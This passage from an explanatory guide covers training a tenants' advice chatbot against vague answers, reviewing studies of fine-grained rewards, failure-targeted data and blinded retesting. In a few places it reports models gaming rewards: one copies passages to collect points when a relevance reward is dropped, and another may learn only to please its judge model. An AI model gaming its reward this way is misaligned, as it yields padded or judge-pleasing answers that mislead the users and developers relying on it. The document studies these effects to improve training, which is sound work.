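| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |

A larger model alone would not have achieved this. Before fine-tuning, a version almost 70 times smaller wrote specific replies 46.5% of the time, only about three percentage points less often than the largest. The scores in the last column reflect both the ranking of candidates and the new training data, so they don't show how specific the replies would have been from the new data alone.

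### Separate rewards for separate faults

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues turned labels on spans of text into rewards for reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 examples of answering questions from supplied passages. Crowd workers then marked three kinds of error in its answers to about 2,800 other questions, and the researchers trained a reward model for each kind.

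| Error | Unit that receives a reward | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9% |

The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence or part of a sentence contained it, so the researchers used these larger units. The workers also compared pairs of answers in the usual way, and a reward model trained on those comparisons predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question.

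During reinforcement learning, each part of a sentence earned 1 point if the reward model found no error and lost 1 if it found one, and whole sentences earned or lost points for factual accuracy in the same way. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model, the total was

$$R = 0.3\sum r_{\text{relevance}} + 0.5\sum r_{\text{facts}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{completeness}}$$

Workers then judged answers to 200 test questions. The model trained with separate rewards made fewer errors of each kind than one trained on ordinary preferences, but its answers were hardly less repetitive or irrelevant than the SFT model's. Ordinary preference training had made the SFT model's answers worse in this way. In direct comparisons, workers judged the separate-reward model's answers more complete 39 times and less complete 19 times, and the rest were ties. They rated its overall quality higher 61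 times and lower 49 times, a gap that could easily be chance. Using the labels clearly reduced some of the labelled faults, but the evidence that people preferred the resulting answers is weak.

The rewards also worked against each other. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became about 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Each accurate sentence it copied still earned a point. Without the reward for facts, the model gave direct answers but invented more. So a team that trains against "incomplete" answers also needs a penalty for irrelevant material, even if irrelevance was rare when the team first counted failures.

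### A reward model for writing

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used the writers' edits they had collected to train reward models. The paper reports 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, of which 1,000 were for training. The researchers trained the models to choose the edited paragraph and to predict the writers' quality scores, then tested them on human judgements from five datasets.

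The best reward model trained on the edits matched those judgements 74.3% of the time, averaged over the datasets. Prompting alone was less accurate. GPT-4o matched them 40.9% of the time, or 54.3% with five examples in the prompt, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched them 64.3% of the time.

The average overstates how well the reward model judges quality, because one dataset compared published fiction with machine imitations. The reward model scored 99.8% on it, but a commercial detector of machine-written text scored 100%, so a high score there is little evidence of an ability to judge quality. On the other four datasets, the reward model averaged about 68% and the detector about 56%. On judgements by ordinary users of a public chatbot comparison site, the reward model scored 51%, which is about chance. It had learned something about professional writers' preferences, which tenants may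 not share.

The researchers also used the writers' edits to fine-tune GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find faulty passages, rewrite them and assemble the new paragraph. The fine-tuned editor produced 20 versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers ranked the version that the reward model scored highest against the draft and an edited version picked at random from those that scored at least as high as the draft.

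| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Original draft | 2.26 |
| Random edited version | 2.09 |
| Version chosen by the reward model | 1.58 |

The random edit was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the gain came from choosing among the edits. The researchers did not retrain the models that wrote the drafts, so the study can't show whether training a model on the chosen versions would improve its first drafts. The chosen versions could be used as SFT examples or as the preferred responses in preference pairs.

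Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that models were far behind trained writers even with detailed instructions. Later in 2025, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reported that expert readers often came to prefer a model's text once researchers had fine-tuned the model on an author's complete works. The fine-tuning also removed ChatGPT's "officious disembodied robovoice", in the paper's words. Fine-tuning on a large body of good writing can evidently change a model's tone without anyone labelling the model's faults, at least when the aim is to imitate one author.

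### From 24 vague responses to a training set

In an invented example, annotators read 200 responses to tenants and mark 24 as vague. Eighteen of those 24 answer advice questions that leave out a fact the model needed. The sample contains 45 such questions, so the model was vague on 40% of them and on about 4% of the other prompts.

One tenant wrote, "My boiler is showing an error code and there's no hot water. What should I do?" The model replied that codes can mean many things and suggested checking the manual, trying a reset and calling an engineer if the problem continued.

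*Setting prompts aside.* The team sets aside the held-out prompts before anyone writes a training example. It can't use the original 200, because they led to the diagnosis. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a fall in vagueness from 40% to 20% takes about 81 prompts of this type. At the rate in the first sample, the team needs about 360 new prompts to find that many. It keeps all 360 so that it can use the others to check whether the model has started asking questions where it should just answer.

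*Choosing the right response.* The team decides that the model should ask for a missing fact only if the fact would change the advice, a short response can't cover the main possibilities, and the user can easily supply it. "How long should I wait before chasing my landlord about a repair?" leaves out what is broken, but a short response can cover the likely cases, such as a day for heating and a week or two for a dripping tap. In the boiler question, the model should ask for the code because there are too many codes to list, a wrong guess about a gas appliance could be dangerous, and the tenant can read the code off the display in a few seconds.

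*Writing the SFT example.* The prompt is the tenant's question, and the new response is: "What make is the boiler, and what code is it showing? Manufacturers use different codes, so I need both to help. Meanwhile, tell your landlord today that you have no hot water." The last sentence gives the tenant something useful to do, whatever the code is.

The first preference pair uses the same prompt, with the new response as the winner and the original vague one as the loser. If all the pairs were like this, the model might learn to answer every question with another question, so the team also writes pairs in which asking is the wrong choice.

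| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler fault, no make or code | Asks for both and suggests telling the landlord | "Codes can mean many things" |
| Boiler fault, with make and code | Explains the code and the next step | Asks for the make |
| How long to wait before chasing a repair | Gives a time for heating and one for a tap | Asks what is broken |
| A handout for all tenants on boiler faults | Gives five general steps | Asks which boiler |

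The last row matters because a model trained only to avoid generalities might not give them even to a user who wants them. Mixing these rows also keeps length from predicting which response is preferred, since the preferred response is shorter in the first row and longer in the others. For the second row, the team has to check that the model can correctly explain what the code means. Otherwise the example would train it to make up specific details.

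Nobody can say in advance what mix of prompts is best, but an even split between prompts that need a question and prompts that don't is a reasonable start. The team can adjust the split using another small set of prompts, but not the held-out ones.

*Collecting enough examples.* Correcting the 18 vague responses and training on them would probably achieve little, because they would make up only about one in 700 examples in a dataset the size of InstructGPT's. If several were about boilers, the model might also learn to ask for missing details only when someone mentions a boiler. The projects described here used far more labelled material, from 1,000 pairs of paragraphs to thousands of conversations. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a narrow habit, judging by the 250 or so corrections in Tülu 3's data.

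The 18 responses are more useful as a specification for collecting other examples. They show which prompts to look for, what went wrong and what a good response would have done. The three conditions for asking a question settle the borderline cases. Writers, or a model that people supervise, can use the responses and conditions to find or write several hundred prompts about deposits, damp and noisy neighbours, and about subjects outside housing, such as a car that won't start. Annotators then check a sample of the new examples with the same codebook.

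The other six vague responses answer different kinds of prompts and share no obvious cause. The team leaves them alone until another batch shows whether any are part of a pattern.

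## Does data aimed at labelled failures work better than other data?

Suppose the team in the boiler example writes 500 training examples about missing facts and retrains the model. On held-out advice questions, vagueness falls from 40% to 20%. The new examples probably helped, but the fall doesn't show that the labelling was worth the trouble, because 500 good answers to tenants' questions of any kind might have reduced vagueness as much.

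To find out, the team needs to train a second copy of the original model on 500 examples with prompts picked at random from the same pool. The same writers answer both sets of prompts under the same instructions, and the training settings are identical. If vagueness falls from 40% to 30% with the random examples and to 20% with the targeted ones, half of the improvement came from having more good data and half from the targeting. If the team compared the targeted model only with the original, it would credit the labels with the whole improvement.

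Several research groups have compared data aimed at a model's failures with random data, mostly on skills such as finance or reading charts, with models or programs finding the failures. The targeted data usually worked better, though often by a small margin.

### Weak skills in finance and law

The most detailed test dates from July 2026. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, began with 1,161 finance and law questions that came with 20,443 written criteria for a good answer, such as citing the controlling statute. Each criterion works much like a failure label, since a response either meets it or doesn't. The method has five steps:

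1. A language model describes the skill that each criterion tests.
2. Models group similar descriptions into a tree, with broad skills at the top and narrow ones at the bottom.
3. The model under test answers every question, and a model judge marks each criterion as passed or failed.
4. A program selects the groups with the lowest pass rates. A group can come from any level of the tree, but it needs more than 30 criteria and can't overlap with another selected group.
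5. A model writes 40 new prompts for each selected group, and a "teacher" model answers them.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of choosing about 1,000 training examples. One was the *EvalTree* (2025) method, which builds a similar tree from whole questions. It can show that a model is weak on a type of tax question, but not that the model keeps missing the exceptions. The other method picked questions at random and had a model write new ones like them. The teacher, the number of examples and the training settings were the same for all three.

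They trained four small open models in each subject and tested them on 13 benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law, none of which shared questions with the diagnosis. The table shows average scores, each followed by ± the standard deviation across repeated tests of the same trained model.

| Subject and model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 40.8 ± 1.1 | 46.0 ± 1.4 |
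| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 ± 1.1 | 43.5 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 ± 0.5 | 38.6 ± 0.0 | 39.8 ± 1.4 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 ± 0.2 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 42.5 ± 0.8 |
| Law, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 ± 2.5 | 51.7 ± 1.4 | 53.0 ± 0.8 |
| Law, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 0.4 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |
| Law, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 ± 0.2 | 50.7 ± 0.2 | 51.7 ± 0.2 |
| Law, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 ± 0.7 | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 51.0 ± 0.8 |

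CRAFT has the highest average in seven of the eight rows, and it beats random selection by about 3 points on average. Most of that lead comes from Llama in both subjects and Qwen3-4B in finance, where CRAFT leads by 4 to 8 points. In the other five rows, the ranges for CRAFT and random selection overlap.

The ranges are also too narrow because they leave out variation between training runs. A model trained again on the same data, or on a new batch made the same way, would score somewhat differently. In a side experiment on how to choose groups from the tree, Qwen3-4B trained with CRAFT's method averaged 50.4 on the legal benchmarks, compared with 53.0 in the main test. That 2.6-point gap is larger than four of CRAFT's eight leads over random selection.

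CRAFT also differed from the random method in more than targeting. CRAFT gave the model that wrote its prompts a description of the skill and of neighbouring skills, which helped the model avoid overlap. The random method had no tree of skills, so some of CRAFT's lead may come from better organised data. Choosing groups at random from the same tree would have separated the effect of targeting from the effect of organisation.

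The side experiment suggests that category size matters. When the researchers took the weakest groups from one fixed level of the tree, the two models they tried averaged between 40.1 and 49.0 on the legal benchmarks, always below the same model's score with random selection in the main test. In finance, however, the fixed levels did much better than random selection. Targeting can therefore do worse than random selection if the categories are too broad or too narrow, which is a reason to try more than one way of dividing up a label such as "vague".

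CRAFT's tables don't include the untrained models, so they can't show whether any of the training helped. CRAFT also used the original criteria only for diagnosis and did not test whether the trained models met more of them. The benchmarks used short formats such as multiple choice, while the diagnosis came from long answers. This makes CRAFT a demanding test of whether the benefit spreads to other tasks, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosed failures became rarer, which a team fixing vagueness would want to know first.

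*EvalTree* reports better results for its method than the table does, where the method beats random selection by only 0.7 points on average and loses in three rows. The researchers trained one model for mathematics and another for data-science programming. Training on examples aimed at weaknesses led to significantly higher scores than training on the same number of examples written from a general description of the benchmark. The researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds, so the result is less likely to be luck. But the test questions came from the same benchmark that was used to find the weaknesses, and targeting may help most on questions like the ones that revealed them.

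### How much of the gain comes from targeting?

*IndustryLLM* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba about a model for industrial purchasing, describes a large test that found a very small difference. The researchers had a small model answer each of roughly 113,000 questions at least eight times, and a larger model scored the answers. About 34,000 questions had low scores because of errors of knowledge. The researchers then trained three versions of the small model on the same total amount of text. The training text for the first was only documents. For the second it also included 25,000 of the low-scoring questions with correct answers, and for the third it included 25,000 questions drawn from the whole collection.

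On 5,000 held-out questions, the average scores out of 5 were 2.159 for documents only, 2.206 with random questions and 2.217 with targeted ones. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from adding questions and answers of any kind. The targeted version beat the random one in 51.6% of comparisons. The researchers call the margin modest and give no confidence interval for it.

The experiment's design may understate the value of targeting. Weak questions made up 30% of the collection, so the random set probably contained about 7,500 of them. Random selection picks up many relevant prompts when a failure is common, so targeting is most worth the extra work when the prompts that cause a failure are rare. The experiment also took place late in pretraining, not in SFT, and the same larger model found the weak questions, wrote the new answers and scored the results.

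In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference on a narrower skill. They tested whether models that accept images can use a chart's legend, the key that shows which colour or marker stands for which series. Qwen3-8B could usually read a legend but often failed to connect an entry to the right line or bar, or to read off its value. They trained one copy of the model on examples that concentrated on these two failures and another on a random selection of examples, with the same training budget.

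| Test (% correct) | Untrained | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legend questions | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Connecting a legend entry to the chart | 52.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Reading off a value | 43.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning about the chart | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| ChartQA, a separate test | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Random examples account for about two thirds of the overall improvement. Targeting nearly doubled the gain in connecting entries to the chart, one of the two failures it aimed at, but added little for the other. Reasoning improved less with targeted examples than with random ones. The paper gives no spreads, so the differences of a point or two on ChartQA could easily be due to chance.

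### Whose failures are they?

A team could save time by using someone else's list of failures from a different model. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested this in *Learn from Weaknesses* with small models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The researchers gave the same tasks to a small model and a larger one, and kept those that only the larger model completed. A model summarised the small model's failures in a report, which guided the writing of more tasks. The researchers then made preference pairs from the steps where the two models acted differently, with the larger model's action as the preferred one.

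They also trained each small model on data that came from another small model's failures. The table shows average success rates across four applications.

| Model trained | Before training | Data from another model's failures | Data from its own failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.7% | 50.8% | 55.2% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 41.4% |

A model's own failures were the better source in seven of the eight combinations of model and application. The exception was EvoCUA-8B on the code editor VSCode, where the other model's failures led to a success rate 1.5 points higher. Using the other model's failures lowered OpenCUA-7B's success rate from 11.9% to 9.9% on spreadsheets and from 31.5% to 27.5% on slides.

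Kim and colleagues also tested a version without the failure report, in which a model wrote the same number of tasks for each application in a single pass. EvoCUA-8B's average rose to 48.8%, a little over half the gain it made with the full method. On VSCode, the version without the report did slightly better than the full method.

A failure taxonomy from another model can be a useful starting point for annotators, but the counts and training examples should come from the model that needs repair. The same applies to a taxonomy from an earlier version of a team's own model, since the most common failures may have changed.

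### The same weakness can need different data

Knowing which questions a model fails isn't enough to decide what the new training examples should contain. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, argue that a model may fail a question because it never learned the fact, because it can't reliably recall it, or because it can recall the fact but not apply it. The first case needs exposure to the fact, the second needs practice in recall, and the third needs worked examples. If two of these cases produce the same failure count, a rule based only on the count can't choose the right remedy for both.

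In tests, when the model failed to recall a fact, it could still pick the right answer from a list 37.8% of the time. In 29.1% of the cases where it failed to apply knowledge, it could neither recall nor recognise any of the facts tested, while in 13.3% it recalled all of them.

They then trained a small model in several rounds on a company's safety and compliance documents and tested it on 600 questions. Choosing remedies at random gave a score of 29.3, choosing them from the observed weakness gave 53.8, and also considering the likely cause gave 58.9. The 5-point gain from adding the cause is near the limit of what chance could produce on 600 questions, so the evidence for it is suggestive. The evidence against choosing the wrong remedy is much stronger, since one version that always trained recall scored only 23.2.

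The cause of a failure can also change during training. Of the items the model still failed to apply after the first round, 57.1% had a different pattern of recognition and recall than before. When Jiang and colleagues diagnosed the cause once and reused that diagnosis in every round, the score fell to 39.0, well below that of the version that ignored causes.

A team fixing vague responses could run into the same problem. The first batch of examples might teach the model to ask for a boiler's error code. If the model then explains the code vaguely, more examples of asking won't help, because it may not know what the code means. Annotators should therefore label a new sample after each round of training and look for causes again before anyone writes more data.

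### Do the results apply to vagueness and tone?

These experiments mostly concern skills and knowledge, which a model may lack. Most chat models can already write a letter that is specific and doesn't apologise, but they don't do it often enough. Untargeted examples might change that habit just as effectively as targeted ones.

That seems especially likely for faults of tone that appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. If 500 new responses on any subject contain no needless apologies, all 500 are examples of the preferred style. A random set contains fewer relevant examples for vagueness that depends on the type of prompt. In the invented sample, 45 of 200 prompts were advice questions with a missing fact, so a random set of 500 would include only about 112 of them. Targeting should help more with this vagueness than with apologies, though none of these experiments tests that prediction.

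The way the researchers found failures also limits the comparison. Questions about charts have known answers, and a program can often check whether an agent completed a task, but a label for tone depends much more on the judge. If the same model judge chooses the training examples and scores the results, the retrained model may have learned only to produce responses that the judge scores highly.

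People's preferences can also mislead. *EvalTree* reports that in votes from a public chatbot comparison site, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of prompts about sensitive communication. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training data aimed at this apparent weakness would therefore have made GPT-4 worse.

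Two older projects, LaMDA and Wu and colleagues' work on separate rewards, come close to the full sequence of human labelling, training and human judgement of the results. They provide more direct evidence about vagueness and unhelpfulness than a finance benchmark does. But neither project trained a comparison model on the same amount of randomly chosen data, so they can't show what targeting added. FINEST can't show this either, because it trained no model.

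### Side effects

Training on a failure can make a model worse at other tasks, even when its average score is higher. In Gupta and colleagues' finance test, Qwen3-8B scored a point higher on average with CRAFT than with random examples. With CRAFT, it scored 82.1 instead of 71.8 on classifying the sentiment of financial text, but 12.7 instead of 21.8 on questions about company filings and 36.5 instead of 48.8 on questions that combine tables and text. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on both sets of questions with the same method, so a repair that doesn't harm one model may still harm another.

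Replacing the responses in existing examples has mixed effects too. *IndustryLLM* kept the SFT prompts but replaced the responses with ones that a stronger model had written and filters had checked. Scores rose by 8.6 points on one programming test, but fell by 1.8 on another and by 0.5 on a test of following instructions. The paper trained each version once, so the small losses may be due to chance.

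Training on new examples that all sound alike may also weaken a model's general knowledge. In another experiment from the same report, the researchers rewrote industrial documents before training on them. With a single genre and style, the model gained 5.1 points on industrial questions but scored 62.6 on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.5 for a model trained on the original documents. With several genres and styles, the industrial gain was 6.7 points and the general score was 63.8. The differences in general knowledge are small, but varying the wording takes little effort. For the tenants' model, it would mean writing new responses that don't all open with "What make is the boiler?"

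Too many targeted examples can also reduce the benefit. Kim and colleagues found that success on spreadsheets and in VSCode rose over the first few rounds of targeted tasks, then fell as they added more. They diagnosed the original model in every round, so they did not adjust the later tasks for what a model would already have learned from the earlier ones.

A model can also overcorrect, replacing one fault with its opposite. The clearest example is Tülu 3, which learned to deny true premises after training on corrections of false ones. A model trained against vagueness could start to invent details or ask needless questions. If only vague responses were counted, both changes would look like improvements.

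Gains may also be limited to prompts like the ones annotators diagnosed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on the random examples improved performance on new questions from the same generator but not on ChartQA. Kim and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each application and reported its results only for that application, so their main results don't show whether learning to use a spreadsheet, for example, helped or harmed performance on other tasks.

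### Retesting with fresh prompts and unmarked responses

A good retest includes prompts that could reveal each of these problems. For the tenants' model, there might be four groups of held-out prompts.

| Fresh prompts | Problem they could reveal |
|---|---|
| Advice questions from tenants that leave out an important fact | The vagueness is still there |
| Similar questions about other subjects, such as a car that won't start | The model learned the new habit only for housing |
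| Questions that need a direct answer or general tips | The model now asks too many questions or invents details |
| Ordinary tasks, such as summarising a letter | The training damaged other abilities |

The original model, the model trained on targeted examples and the model trained on random examples all answer every prompt, with the same system instructions and settings. Someone who won't do any labelling removes the models' names from the responses, gives each a random number and shuffles them together. Annotators then label the whole batch using one version of the codebook.

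Blinding works best when the annotators' files leave out the information they shouldn't see. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged what happened to a model's answers after either a targeted or a random change to its internal workings. The external annotator's form left out both the type of change and the result of an automatic filter. The two agreed on 84% of the yes-or-no judgements (kappa 0.68). The study didn't retrain the model, but the same kind of form would suit retesting models after retraining.

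If a model has picked out likely failures beforehand, annotators should not see its labels either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) removed a model's preliminary labels from lines of text, shuffled the lines and showed each one to annotators with the rest of the response greyed out but still visible. Annotators need that context to judge a fault such as a repeated apology. For languages other than English, however, they first saw the lead annotator's labels for a translation. They could override these labels, but using the same procedure in a retest could spread the lead annotator's mistakes to the others.

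Even careful blinding can fail if the retrained model has an obvious new habit. An annotator who notices that some responses open with a question may guess that those came from the retrained model. It helps to use annotators who didn't write the training examples, and to ask them at the end to guess which model wrote each response in a sample. If they guess well, their verdicts on borderline cases deserve less trust.

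Annotators can also miss new errors in unfamiliar subjects. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two annotators compared revised responses with the originals. They marked some as "unfamiliar" and said they couldn't rule out new faults in the revisions. A retest should also let annotators mark responses as unfamiliar, because otherwise they may accept a confident but invented explanation of an error code as a specific, helpful answer.

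Comparing targeted examples with random ones requires a larger retest. Detecting a fall in vagueness from 40% to 20% takes 81 advice questions per model, while telling 20% with targeted examples from 30% with random ones takes about 293. A team needs this comparison to decide whether to keep paying for labels, ideally with more than one training run of each kind. If it only needs to decide whether to release the retrained model, it can leave out the model trained on random examples and check that vagueness has fallen without new faults appearing.
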